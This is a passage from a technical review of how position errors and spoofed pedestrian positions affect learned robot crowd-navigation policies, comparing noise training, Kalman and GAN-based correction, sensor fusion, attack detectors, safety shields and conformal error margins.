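To make the calculation possible, Li and colleagues (not the group that surveyed attacks on embodied AI) assume that only the first observation of the episode is wrong. They argue that an early error affects everything that follows. But a misaligned camera produces an error at every step. Their general model does allow errors at every step, but it limits their combined size. If the combined size is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, a constant offset of 0.2 m in one coordinate reaches 1.26 m after 40 steps.

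## Can training or input correction reduce the harm?

CARRL and the training penalties protect against any error within a bound. Two simpler approaches are to train the policy on imperfect positions and to correct the positions before the policy receives them. Both can help when the errors resemble those the developers planned for. Wu and colleagues report the most impressive correction result, but a one-line formula would probably have been enough to pass their test.

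### What a policy learns from noisy positions

When a policy is trained on exact positions, an observed gap of 20 cm is always a true gap of 20 cm, and the usual reward does not favor a wider one. If noise is added to the positions, the same observation may mean a true gap of 5 cm in one episode and 35 cm in another, and some episodes end in a collision. The Q-value for passing at an observed gap of 20 cm settles at the average of these outcomes.

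Suppose the error along the line between the robot and the pedestrian is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the goal is worth 0.35 at that moment. Passing at an observed gap of 20 cm then causes a collision 2.3 per cent of the time. The collision penalty, the lost goal and the penalty for close passes together reduce the expected return by about 0.031, compared with about 0.005 at 30 cm. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the extra 10 cm is worth a delay of up to 0.7 s, whereas it would not be worth any delay if the positions were exact.

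This averaging also explains why the wider margin may not stop a crafted error. At an observed gap of 0.3 m, noise causes a collision only about once in 740 passes, so the policy gains little by leaving more room. A crafted error of 0.23 m per coordinate can shift the person's observed position by 0.33 m on every pass, which is more than the gap. The penalty in state-adversarial training targets such errors directly.

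The margin also depends on how much noise is added in training, which can be small. *UEREBot* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to avoid fast obstacles, adds errors of up to 0.05 m to each coordinate of an obstacle's position and up to 0.20 m/s to each component of its velocity. By comparison, the lidar tracker described earlier had average errors of 0.13 to 0.18 m.

Random noise in training may not prepare a policy for a constant offset either. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) tested this with a robot hand whose policy had trained on position noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The policy kept more than 60 per cent of the goal-reaching reward when the noise rose to 3 cm. But in one of the two tasks, large constant offsets made it perform worse than a policy that received no position estimates and relied on the hand's joint sensors. A misaligned camera on a mobile robot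 causes the same kind of offset.

### Does the noise itself make the difference?

To find out whether training with noise helps, researchers have to train the same system with and without it. *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (2026) made this comparison for a network that draws an obstacle map from camera images. The overlap between the predicted and true obstacles, divided by their combined area, was 0.909 when training included random variations in camera position, zoom, pixel noise and colour, and 0.570 when it did not.

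The network also tolerated some errors beyond its training range. Camera position and angle errors four times as large as in training lowered the score only from 0.912 to 0.873, but a zoom factor of 0.7 lowered it to 0.68. Tolerance of one kind of error is therefore weak evidence of tolerance of another. The test also measured map accuracy, not how often a robot hit someone.

Navigation studies often lack this comparison. In *Deep-Learned Collision Avoidance Policy for Distributed Multi-Agent Navigation*, Long, Liu and Pan (2016) trained a network on about 310,000 examples to imitate ORCA, adding noise to the laser distances. In 100 scenes with an L-shaped obstacle, the network failed in 2 and ORCA in 15. In one cluttered scene, the network's average safety margin was 0.33 m, compared with 0.14 m for ORCA with a protective radius of 0.2 m.

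Something other than noise may explain the wider margin. The training examples came from versions of ORCA with protective radii of 0.2 m and 0.5 m, so the network could have learned a wider margin from the 0.5 m examples. Long and colleagues did not train a version without noise for comparison. CADRL's developers trained versions with and without noise, and the one trained with noise did better on a physical robot.

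### NavG: training with real detectors

Adding noise to coordinates cannot reproduce a missed person or a pillar mistaken for one. Zhang and colleagues, the developers of NavG, therefore used two real detectors during training. Their policy trained in eight simulated layouts, including corridors, a lobby and a maze. After each pass through all eight, the source of pedestrian positions changed, alternating between

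- exact positions,
- exact positions with normally distributed noise,
- a laser-based detector,
- a camera-based detector.

NavG also receives a thinned-out laser scan and a set of guidance points, which mark the middle of gaps between obstacles. The scan can reveal a person the detector has missed. In one example, the detector missed a pedestrian standing close to a wall, but the robot still moved aside because the laser readings showed a round shape there.

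Zhang and colleagues tested each planner 50 times in each layout, with new obstacle and pedestrian positions each time. Half the runs used the laser detector and half used the camera detector. Four of the layouts had pedestrians, so each planner had 200 runs with pedestrians. The planners were NavG, two reduced versions of NavG, DRL-VO (another learned policy) and STC-TEB (which optimises the robot's path directly).

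| Planner | Success among pedestrians | Detours that passed behind the person |
|---|---|---|
| NavG | 96% | 74% |
| NavG without guidance points | 80% | 54% |
| NavG without guidance points or the common input format | 64% | 44% |
| DRL-VO | 78% | 42% |
| STC-TEB | 72% | 56% |

The results table and two passages give NavG's success rate as 96 per cent, but another passage gives 92. Passing behind people may partly explain its success, because a robot that misjudges a person's walking speed has more time to slow down behind the person than in front.

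The reduced versions show that the guidance points and the common input format, which arranges all inputs by direction around the robot, were useful. They don't show whether the mixed training was useful, because no version was trained on exact positions alone. No test used exact positions either, so the results don't show how many failures the detectors caused. The tests used the same eight layouts as the training.

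Zhang and colleagues report no separate collision rate. If all eight of NavG's failed runs were collisions, the rate was 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 8 per cent. If some were timeouts, the collision rate was lower.

A change in training can raise a policy's success rate and also make it hit pedestrians more often. *TASC* (2026) compared a policy trained with varying numbers of pedestrians with one always trained with seven. In tests with seven pedestrians, the varied-crowd policy succeeded more often, in 89.2 per cent of episodes against 86.2, but it also hit pedestrians more often, in 8.6 per cent against 7.2. Its success rate was still higher because it hit fewer walls and ran out of time less often. The fixed-crowd policy came from a single training run, so the comparison is tentative.

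### Policies with no position list to correct

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*, remove the position list. They are a different group from the one that tested false obstacle positions. In their system, VOP-Nav, a network takes several successive lidar scans and predicts which speeds are safe in each direction. It learns this in simulation from velocity obstacles computed with exact positions, but doesn't need those positions after training.

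In a simulated square with 20 moving obstacles, VOP-Nav succeeded in 83.7 per cent of runs and collided in 15.7 per cent. ORCA, which had exact positions, succeeded in 76.9 per cent and collided in 19.9 per cent. In three of the other four environments, however, ORCA collided less often, and VOP-Nav's higher success rates came from fewer timeouts. In the simulated office, for example, ORCA collided in 8.8 per cent of runs and VOP-Nav in 14.9 per cent, but ORCA ran out of time in 43.5 per cent. The robots also moved much faster than most service robots, and VOP-Nav averaged about 2 m/s or more.

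### Kalman filtering

State-based systems usually smooth pedestrian positions before passing them to the policy. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new measurement. In its simplest form, it predicts the next position from the current estimate and velocity,

p⁻ = p + vΔt,

and then moves part of the way towards the measurement z:

p = p⁻ + K(z − p⁻), with K = P/(P + R).

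P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the measurement error. If the errors have standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.2 m, respectively, K is 0.2. A predicted coordinate of 3.0 m and a measurement of 3.5 m then give an estimate of 3.1 m. A full filter also updates the velocity and P at each step.

The filter reduces independent noise but not a constant offset. It can also fill short gaps in detection. In *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (2026), the filter keeps predicting a person's path when the lidar briefly loses them. *Robust Dynamic Object Detection in Cluttered Indoor Scenes via Learned Spatiotemporal Cues* (2026) suggests that, in some tests, similar predictions helped its detector find more of the people walking between obstacles than another detector did. Samavi and colleagues project the filter's estimate forward to make up for their tracker's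 delay.

### A network that corrects false positions

Wu and colleagues wanted a correction that works with and without an attack and needs no separate attack detector. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One of them, the generator, receives six numbers for each obstacle, which give its previous position, its previous velocity and its current position as reported to the robot, and outputs an estimate of the true current position.

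The discriminator receives the previous position and velocity with either the true current position or the generator's estimate. It outputs the probability D that the position is the true one. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

E[log D(z)] + E[log(1 − D(z̃))],

where z contains the true position and z̃ the generated one. The generator minimises

E[log(1 − D(z̃))] + mean ‖z − z̃‖.

The first term rewards the generator for estimates that the discriminator classifies as true positions. Because z and z̃ differ only in the current position, the second term is the average distance between the estimated and true positions. The generator is therefore also trained against the true position in every example, as in ordinary supervised learning. The data consisted of 1,055,791 examples from ORCA simulations.

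During a run, the policy receives the generator's estimates instead of the reported positions. The generator then uses each estimate as the previous position in the next step. The results below are for 1 to 10 obstacles.

| Condition | Success without correction | Success with correction |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Disturbance attack | 66.9% | 95.5% |
| Replacement attack | 57.3% | 96.3% |

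The paper's introduction gives different figures for the two uncorrected rates under attack, 68.3 and 52.2 per cent, but the improvement is large with either set.

With 11 to 14 obstacles, correction raised the success rate to 67.1 per cent under the disturbance attack and 68.0 per cent under the replacement attack, but lowered it from 82.1 to about 66.8 per cent without an attack. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower success rates in dense scenes to the planner's weakness there. That weakness does not explain why the planner succeeded much more often with correct positions when the generator had not altered them.

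### Would simple arithmetic have worked?

The attacks changed positions but left velocities correct, and they began at the fifth time step, when the robot already had correct earlier positions. In the paper's motion model, a robot keeps its velocity for a whole time step of 0.25 s, so its next position is

**p**ₜ = **p**ₜ₋₁ + 0.25·**v**ₜ₋₁.

If the simulated obstacles move by the same rule, this formula recovers their true positions exactly. For example, an obstacle at (2, 1) with a velocity of (−0.6, 0.8) m/s must next be at (1.85, 1.2), whatever position the attacker reports. The robot can repeat the calculation at every step and never needs the reported position. Its success rate would be 98.8 per cent, the same as with exact positions and higher than with the generator.

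This depends on the obstacle keeping its recorded velocity until the next step. If the recorded velocity were one step out of date, a 0.2 m/s change in speed would cause a 5 cm error. The generator's average error was 0.032 under the disturbance attack and 0.022 under the replacement attack, or about 3 cm and 2 cm if the unit is metres.

The generator probably learned something close to this formula. In training, the reported position was a random value from the standard normal distribution. If that value was unrelated to the true position, the generator could best reduce the distance term by ignoring the reported position. The test results fit this explanation. Success with the generator was almost the same whether the reported positions were correct, disturbed or replaced, and it stayed close to its usual level when Wu and colleagues used wider distributions of false positions.

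The experiments did not test the formula on its own. Doing that, or giving the generator a constant in place of the reported position, would show whether the generator adds anything. The results so far show that correct velocities are enough to undo an attack on positions, but not that the generator can detect a false position.

### Was the comparison with filters fair?

Wu and colleagues also tried a Kalman filter and a particle filter, which represents possible positions with weighted samples. The Kalman filter reached 69.4 per cent success under the disturbance attack and 69.3 per cent under the replacement attack. The particle filter, with 50 samples, reached 59.6 and 60.0 per cent, and under the disturbance attack it did worse than no correction.

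A suitably tuned Kalman filter should have done far better. With the correct starting position and velocity, the prediction p⁻ is exact. A filter that assumes very large measurement errors has a K close to zero, so it barely changes the prediction and would make the same calculation as the formula above.

Wu and colleagues fitted the filter's motion model to data with a standard software toolbox. They do not state what measurement error the filter assumed or whether it used the reported velocities. The filter's success rate under the disturbance attack was barely higher than without correction, so it may have given the false positions too much weight or made poor predictions. The generator did better than these two filters as configured, but this does not show that filters are unsuitable for the task.

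### Attacks that this test left out

On many robots, an attack on positions would also change the velocities. *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* calculates a pedestrian's velocity from consecutive positions. In the deployment described in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), the policy receives positions but no velocities from the laser detector. If each coordinate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 m, velocities calculated over 0.25 s would have errors with a standard deviation of 5.7 m/s, several times walking speed.

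An attacker could also choose a false velocity that looks plausible. If a reported velocity is wrong by 0.3 m/s, a correction that relies on it is off by 7.5 cm after one step and by 60 cm after two seconds.

If an attack began at the first step, the correction would have no accurate starting position. If the first estimate is 1 m off and the correction then only adds up velocities, every later estimate is also 1 m off. The same thing happens without an attacker when someone steps out from behind a wall and the first detection is inaccurate. A Kalman filter handles this better because it keeps using new measurements. If the errors are random and centred on the true position, averaging 16 readings reduces a standard deviation of 1 m to 0.25 m, but this takes four seconds at this time step.

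A slow drift is harder to correct. Suppose an attacker moves a pedestrian's reported position by an extra 2 cm at each step and adds 0.08 m/s to the reported velocity. The position and velocity remain consistent with each other, but after 2.5 seconds the position is off by 20 cm. Neither the formula nor a filter that uses only these numbers could distinguish this from a person walking slightly faster, so detecting it would require independent information about the person.

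### Combining sensors

A second sensor can supply that information. The clearest benefit in recent tests is that combined sensors miss people less often. *Dynamic Object Detection and Tracking in Construction* (2026) tracked a worker from a four-legged robot. Lidar alone produced 1,038 position estimates, while lidar with a fisheye camera produced 2,061, partly because the combination kept track of the worker during pauses to lay bricks. However, the average error in distance rose from 0.18 to 0.3 m.

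*CLIFE* (2026), which describes a system for roadside units, measured tracking with a score that falls with missed people, false detections and identity switches. On sunny recordings, the camera scored 67.7, the lidar 76.4 and the two together 78.6. In another set of recordings, the camera scored 63.2, the lidar 60.1 and the two together 65.4. Combining the sensors added only 2.2 points to the better sensor's score in each set, but an operator doesn't have to know in advance which sensor will do better.

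Only one of these recent tests measured how combining sensors affects navigation. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Navigation System for Library Service Robot Based on Unitree Go2 Edu*, tested a robot with a conventional planner among two or three pedestrians in a library. It succeeded in 88 per cent of missions with lidar and a depth camera, 84 per cent with lidar alone and 79 per cent with the camera alone. The main test had 50 missions in each kind of scene. At that sample size, the difference between 88 and 84 per cent is two missions, which could easily be chance.

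That robot treats a place as occupied if either sensor reports an obstacle there. An attacker would have to fool both sensors to hide a person, but only one to create a false obstacle that blocks the robot.

Averaging the two sensors has a different weakness, which is that it barely reduces an error in the more precise sensor. Suppose the lidar's error has a standard deviation of 0.15 m and the camera's 0.5 m. The usual weighting, in inverse proportion to the variance, gives the lidar 92 per cent of the weight. If someone shifts the lidar's estimate by 1 m, the combined position moves by 92 cm, compared with 8 cm for the same shift in the camera's estimate. The disagreement might not raise an alarm, because a limit of three standard deviations of their difference would allow the sensors to differ by almost 1.6 m.

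### Detecting an attack

A detector compares incoming data with predicted values and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Most work on these detectors aims to protect a robot's estimate of its own position. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a system that detects false satellite positioning data by combining a model of the vehicle's motion with a Kalman filter. It also cites a review that identifies combining several sensors as the most promising defence, but the survey found no implementations designed for four-legged robots.

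False positions sent between robots are closer to the pedestrian problem. *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals* (2025) simulated robots driving in formation. When the second robot received false positions for the first, it left its path, and the third and fourth followed it off course. With the framework's correction on, all the robots stayed close to their intended paths. A pedestrian's intended path is unknown, unlike the paths planned for these robots.

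Wu and colleagues' correction runs all the time, and it lowers success by about 3 percentage points when there is no attack. In their scenes with up to 10 obstacles, it would improve the overall success rate only if more than about 7 to 11 per cent of runs were under attack. If attacks are rarer, the robot would do better with a detector that switches the correction on when needed, as long as false alarms are uncommon. Wu and colleagues object to detectors because each type of attack needs its own and a false alarm replaces good data with a correction.

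A simple detector that rejected every reported position more than 0.5 m from the predicted one would catch about 88 per cent of the disturbed positions in that test. It would not reject the 2 cm steps of a slow drift.

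## Can a separate safety check catch the policy's mistakes?

A safety filter may still prevent a collision when a position error remains after training and correction. This separate component checks each command from the policy and replaces it if it looks unsafe. In one test of 1,839 simulated episodes with moving people, a filter halved the share that ended in a collision, but it had everyone's exact position. A filter that uses the same false position as the policy can let the same dangerous command through.

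### How a filter decides

At each control step, the policy proposes a command. The filter uses a model of the robot and the pedestrians to predict the next second or so, then checks whether the robot would still have a safe way to continue, such as braking to a stop without touching anyone. If so, the robot carries out the command.

If the policy's command fails the check, the filter can either switch to a prepared fallback, such as braking, or compute the smallest change to the command that makes it pass. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes both options in its review of earlier designs.

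A control barrier function is a simple way to find that smallest change. It is a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety, such as the gap between the robot and a pedestrian. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

so the gap may shrink quickly only while it is large. Suppose a person is standing 1 m ahead, γ is 0.5 per second and the policy commands 1 m/s. The filter lowers the speed to 0.5 m/s. When the gap has shrunk to 0.4 m, it allows only 0.2 m/s, so the robot never quite reaches the person.

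If the person walks towards the robot at 0.6 m/s and the gap is 1 m, the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s. A robot that cannot reverse then has no permitted command. The condition guarantees safety only if the designer can show that a permitted command always exists, which is difficult in a crowd.

Reachability analysis computes which situations are safe, so an engineer doesn't have to choose a suitable h. It works backwards from a collision to find every situation in which some movement by the pedestrian leads to contact whatever the robot does. The filter overrides the policy just before the robot enters one of these situations. The calculation usually covers a grid of situations. With 50 grid points for each of the two coordinates of the pedestrian's relative position and the two components of the robot's velocity, the grid has 6.25 million cells. Adding a second pedestrian's position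 raises that to 15.6 billion. A neural network can approximate the result for larger problems, but approximation errors weaken the guarantee.

Reachability can also work forwards, from where a person is now to everywhere they could be later. Someone who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 3 m after two seconds. Treating all that space as off limits would stop the robot in most corridors. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that predicts a range of likely actions for each person and treats only the space those actions could reach as off limits.

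### Margins from past errors

A conformal interval is an error margin set from past prediction errors. Take n past errors, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the k-th smallest as the margin, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Here α is the share of future errors that may exceed the margin, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and a target of 95 per cent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 m, the robot allows for the person being anywhere within 0.4 m of the predicted position.

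Huang and colleagues give the proof, which uses ranks. The 99 old errors and the new one make 100 numbers. If the new error is equally likely to take any rank among them, it has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest old error. The argument does not depend on how good the predictor is or how its errors are distributed, but a poor predictor results in a wider margin.

It does require the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. This assumption fails if the robot collects its errors among people strolling through a lobby and then drives through a station at rush hour. It also fails if an attacker chooses when to cause a large error.

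Coverage is the share of errors that fall within the margin. It is an average over many predictions, so a margin with 95 per cent coverage could contain nearly all errors in an empty hall but a much smaller share in a doorway. Coverage also differs from the collision rate, because a person can be outside the margin without being in the robot's way, and a single badly timed miss can cause a collision.

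The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of predictions grows. Huang and colleagues predict five steps ahead, or 1.25 s, with α = 0.05 for each person and step. Their bound on the probability of avoiding everyone is

1 − α × people × steps.

The lower bound is 75 per cent with one person but −150 per cent with ten people, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 95 per cent for ten people over five steps would require an α of 0.001 and at least 999 past errors for each margin.

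### Adapting the margin

An adaptive interval changes as the robot drives. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, compare each prediction with the person's position when that moment arrives, then update the margin m:

m ← m − η(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a successful prediction shrinks the margin by 1 cm and a miss widens it by 9 cm. These changes balance when one prediction in ten misses, which is the target.

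The best η depends on how quickly the crowd changes. For each person and prediction step, Yao and colleagues therefore run three versions, with η from 0.05 to 0.2, and favour whichever has recently worked best. With a 90 per cent target, measured coverage was between 90.2 and 92.3 per cent.

But the margin widens only after a miss. At 9 cm per miss, it takes ten misses to grow from 0.1 m to 1 m. Long-run coverage also doesn't limit when the misses happen. In a 40-step encounter, 90 per cent coverage allows four misses, and an attacker could time all four for when the robot passes the person.

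### Does better coverage prevent collisions?

Yao and colleagues tested adaptive intervals in the simulator written for SARL, with 20 people in a 12 m by 12 m area. The people did not avoid the robot. The policy takes the intervals as input and learns from them, so the method is not a separate filter. During training, the policy receives a penalty for entering the space around a person's current position or either of the first two predicted positions, with each space enlarged by its interval. Training raises the weight of this penalty whenever the average total per episode exceeds a set limit.

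The tests used 1,250 cases for each of three training runs, first in the training conditions and then in three changed crowds. In the first changed crowd, a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 m/s. In the second, the social force model, which steers people by simulated attraction and repulsion, replaced ORCA for everyone. In the third, people walked in tight groups. The table gives collision rates.

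| Method | Training conditions | Fast walkers | Social force model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 27.5% | 35.0% | 4.9% | 46.7% |
| Policy without intervals | 7.3% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 28.9% |
| Policy with intervals as input only | 5.9% | 23.0% | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| Policy with intervals as input and in the training cost | 2.9% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

The full method had the lowest collision rate of these four in every crowd, with success rates of 87 to 99 per cent. But it still collided more than four times as often among fast walkers as in the training conditions. Its intervals widened when predictions failed, but wider intervals don't make the robot faster or give it more room.

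Much of the improvement came from longer routes. In the training conditions, the full method averaged 17.5 s per successful trip, compared with 12.9 s for the policy without intervals. When Yao and colleagues loosened the limits on the training cost enough to cut travel time to 13.6 s, the collision rate rose to 5.4 per cent. The policy that received intervals only as input took 13.4 s and collided in 5.9 per cent of cases, so the two were almost equally safe at similar travel times. This comparison is tentative because the looser limits were tested with a single training run. Yao and colleagues also did not test the training cost with a fixed margin, which would show whether the intervals had to adapt at all.

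Intervals did not protect a policy from a wrong assumption about whether people would give way. When Yao and colleagues trained the full method among people who avoided the robot and tested it among people who ignored it, it collided in 49.5 per cent of cases. When they trained it among people who ignored the robot, it collided in 2.9 per cent of cases when tested among people who ignored it and 0.1 per cent among people who avoided it.

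People also react to the robot, so margins measured in a crowd without a robot may be too small once one drives through it. Huang and colleagues address this problem for a predictive controller rather than a learned policy. Their controller makes a plan, simulates people's reactions to it, sets new margins from the prediction errors and plans again.

In 100 simulated cases with ten people, margins based on a crowd without the robot covered 85 per cent of the predicted paths, and margins based on the simulated reactions covered 93 per cent. The planner with lower coverage succeeded in 99 cases, the one with higher coverage in 98, and ORCA, which used no such margins, in 99. The scenes were too easy for better coverage to visibly reduce collisions, and a difference of one case could easily be chance.

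The planner also predicted people's reactions using ORCA, the same method that controlled the simulated people in the test. Huang and colleagues expect real people's reactions to be harder to predict.

### When the margins leave no path

Wide intervals can leave a planner with no path that satisfies all the margins. When this happens, Huang and colleagues have the robot reuse the most recent plan that satisfied them. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the robot follows that plan for more than the five predicted steps.

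CoCoNav separates planning from checking. The planner treats the margins as preferences, so it always produces a path. The check compares the whole path with the full margins. If the path fails, the check tries prepared alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down or braking while turning, and picks the passing one with the best combination of clearance and smoothness. If none passes, the robot brakes and the software records that it had no certified command.

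Guo and colleagues prove a limit on the share of steps in which the robot comes too close to someone. It is the sum of

- the chosen miss rate,
- the share of steps with a missing pedestrian track,
- the share of steps without a certified command,
- a start-up term that shrinks as the run gets longer.

The limit includes the cases where the check cannot help. But the guarantee is weak for a single encounter because the start-up term shrinks very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/log T after T steps. If the constant that scales this term were 1, the term would still be about 0.20 after 3,000 steps, which take a minute at the robot planner's rate of 50 steps per second.

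The margins also grow with the number of people. At each step, the method combines all the prediction errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and applies the resulting margin to every person. If each prediction is off by 0.2 m, the combined error is 0.4 m with four people and 0.69 m with twelve.

Guo and colleagues tested CoCoNav in nine simulated settings with 4 to 12 moving people and ran each setting ten times. CoCoNav reached the goal in 83 of the 90 runs and had 2 collisions, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 8 per cent for the collision rate. In one setting, all ten runs reached the goal even though one of them included a collision.

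An older method that imposed adaptive intervals as strict limits kept collisions low, but the robot often failed to reach its goal. With eight people walking towards the robot, the older method took 102 s on average, compared with 39 s for CoCoNav, and none of its runs succeeded within the time limit. In the tests with a changed crowd, its margins repeatedly became infinite.

The check had a smaller effect than the choice of planner. With eight people, the planner kept an average minimum distance of 0.52 m and took 26.8 s without the check, compared with 0.56 m and 28.8 s with it. The minimum distance varied by 4 to 8 cm from run to run, so the 4 cm difference may be chance.

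### EvoPlan's shield

In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) put a filter around two trained policies without changing the policies. They derived the filter's 17 rules from recordings of people driving robots along pavements by remote control. The rules must always hold, and they include a speed limit and a clearance of at least 0.5 m from pedestrians in front.

The policy chooses whether to stop, move forward, turn left or turn right. The shield intervenes if the chosen action would break a condition and would bring the robot within 1 m of a person or obstacle in the next five steps. It then predicts the outcome of all four actions, assuming people keep their current velocities, and selects the one that satisfies the conditions by the largest margin. It can also give some weight to the policy's preference.

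Nukapotula and colleagues ran the same 1,839 episodes with and without the shield in simulated buildings with moving people. PointNav is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the simpler network was trained to imitate it. The last column covers the remaining episodes, including those where the robot stopped away from the goal or ran out of time.

| Policy | Shield | Reached goal without hitting anyone | Ended in collision | Ended otherwise |
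|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav | Off | 58.7% | 38.1% | 3.2% |
| PointNav | On | 57.6% | 18.5% | 23.9% |
| Simpler network | Off | 32.1% | 30.1% | 37.8% |
| Simpler network | On | 32.7% | 5.2% | 62.1% |

The shield prevented many collisions, but in most of those cases the robot failed to arrive instead, so hardly any more trips succeeded. Failing to arrive is better than colliding when pedestrians are around, but an operator would still have to rescue a robot that fails to arrive in a quarter of its trips.

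PointNav's remaining collisions were mostly with people who came from the side or from behind. In a separate run of the same test, the shield cut collisions with people in front of the robot from 241 to 44, but it cut collisions with people crossing the robot's path only from 455 to 297. An earlier version of the shield checked only the space in front of the robot at the next step and missed many people who were about to cross.

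A safety shield can also disrupt the policy it protects. PointNav has a memory of its recent actions, and when the shield replaces one of them, the memory no longer matches what the camera shows. When the shield gave no weight to the policy's preferences, PointNav's success rate fell by 4.3 percentage points. A small weight removed most of that loss because the shield stopped replacing actions for little extra safety.

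### Can the policy detect its own mistakes?

A filter would be simpler if the policy gave a warning when its uncertainty was high. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested this with six policies that follow written directions through simulated homes. The homes had no moving people, so the collisions were with walls and furniture.

Three signals from each policy were tested for how well they predicted a collision within the next three movements: how evenly the policy spread its scores over the available actions, how far the best action's score was ahead of the next, and how likely the policy was to stop. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen risky decision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

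On the main set of routes, the policies' own signals scored between 0.301 and 0.673, while the distance to obstacles in the depth images scored between 0.759 and 0.832. A developer could still use a signal that scored well below 0.5 by reversing it, but the direction differed from policy to policy.

The policy's next choice was seldom a safe substitute either. Only 0.4 to 4.0 per cent of risky decisions had a safe alternative that scored close to the chosen action.

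These results concern visual policies and stationary obstacles, but a policy's scores are probably no better at revealing false pedestrian positions, which usually look ordinary. Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and check how much they disagree. Disagreement can reveal a scene unlike those in training, but if all the networks receive the same plausible false position, they may agree on the wrong command.

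### A filter with the same false position

The main objection to a separate filter is that it can rely on the same wrong position as the policy. In the example at the start, the tracker places the pedestrian 20 cm too far south, so the robot appears to have 4 cm to spare as it passes. A filter that uses the tracker's output and only rules out contact would let the robot drive on.

None of the tests above measured this, because none of them deliberately falsified the positions that the check used.

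| Study | Check | Moving people | Information the check used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Intervals in the policy's input and training cost | Yes, simulated | Exact positions |
| Huang and colleagues | Intervals as limits on a planner | Yes, simulated | Exact positions |
| Guo and colleagues | Test of each path before the robot follows it | Yes, simulated | Tracked positions |
| Nukapotula and colleagues | Shield around a learned policy | Yes, simulated | Exact positions |
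| Pham and colleagues | Guard around a learned policy | No | Simulated depth images and the robot's own movement |

EvoPlan's shield halved collisions, but it read people's positions from the simulator, while the PointNav policy worked from camera and depth images. The result therefore shows what a filter can do with perfect sensing.

Adaptive intervals do not solve the problem, because on a real robot they respond only to the difference between a person's predicted position and the position the tracker later reports. If a misaligned camera always places the person 0.5 m too far left, both positions are off by 0.5 m and the difference between them can be zero. The interval then shrinks even though the robot is still wrong about where the person is. A slow drift that also changes the reported velocity is just as hard to detect. Random jitter does widen the interval, because it makes successive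 reports disagree. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration ignores perception errors.

### Adding a margin for measurement error

The simplest remedy is to subtract the largest expected position error from the reported gap. In the control barrier example, suppose the person is 0.2 m closer than reported. When the robot touches them, the reported gap is still 0.2 m, so the filter allows a speed of 0.1 m/s. That contact is much gentler than one at 1 m/s, but if the filter subtracts 0.2 m from every reported gap, the robot stops short of the person. CARRL builds a similar allowance into the policy's choice of action.

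A comfortable passing distance also allows for some position error. If a filter requires 0.5 m of clearance, it can miss a collision only when the pedestrian's estimated position is at least 0.5 m too far from the robot. That margin covers the average errors of the lidar tracker described earlier, but many single-camera errors exceed it, as do the metre-sized errors in Wu and colleagues' attacks.

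Developers could include measurement error in a conformal interval by comparing predictions with positions from motion capture instead of the tracker's own output. The interval would then cover both prediction error and measurement error, provided the robot later works in similar conditions. The interval could not keep adapting in the same way after deployment, because the robot would no longer have the true positions.

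Larger margins use up the free space between the robot and the person. In the corridor that Samavi and colleagues simulated, a robot and a person passing each other leave about 0.69 m free. A lidar error of 0.18 m and a prediction margin of 0.3 m take up 0.48 m of that, so the robot can just get by. With a camera error of 0.5 m, the total is 0.8 m, which is more than the free space, so the robot has to wait until the person has left the corridor.

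### Using a separate sensor

A filter with its own sensor can catch errors that a larger margin would miss. For example, the policy could use tracked positions from a camera while the filter uses raw lidar distances. The filter could then stop the robot for something 0.5 m ahead without recognising it as a person or estimating its velocity.

The benefit of a separate safety filter depends on how often its sensor and the policy's sensor fail together. Suppose a position error would cause a collision in 1 encounter in 100, and the filter misses 1 dangerous command in 20. If the failures are independent, a collision happens in 1 encounter in 2,000. If the filter also fails every time a position error would cause a collision, the rate stays at 1 in 100. Both sensors can fail together when a pillar hides a person from both, or when a delay in the robot's computer affects both signals.

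Pham and colleagues built a separate safety check that compares every forward movement with the current depth image and blocks any that would leave the robot within 5 cm of an obstacle. After blocking a movement, it turns the robot to the nearest clear heading, moves it one step and returns control to the policy. The check takes 8.5 ms on an ordinary processor and does not use the policy's scores.

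The guard also uses the robot's own movement to detect contact. If the robot tries to drive forward and moves less than 1 cm, the guard records the position and heading and blocks further attempts there. This signal predicted collisions better than the depth image did, with an AUROC of 0.862 to 0.981. But it works only after the robot has hit something at that spot, so it can stop the robot from pushing repeatedly against a wall but can't prevent the first collision with a pedestrian.

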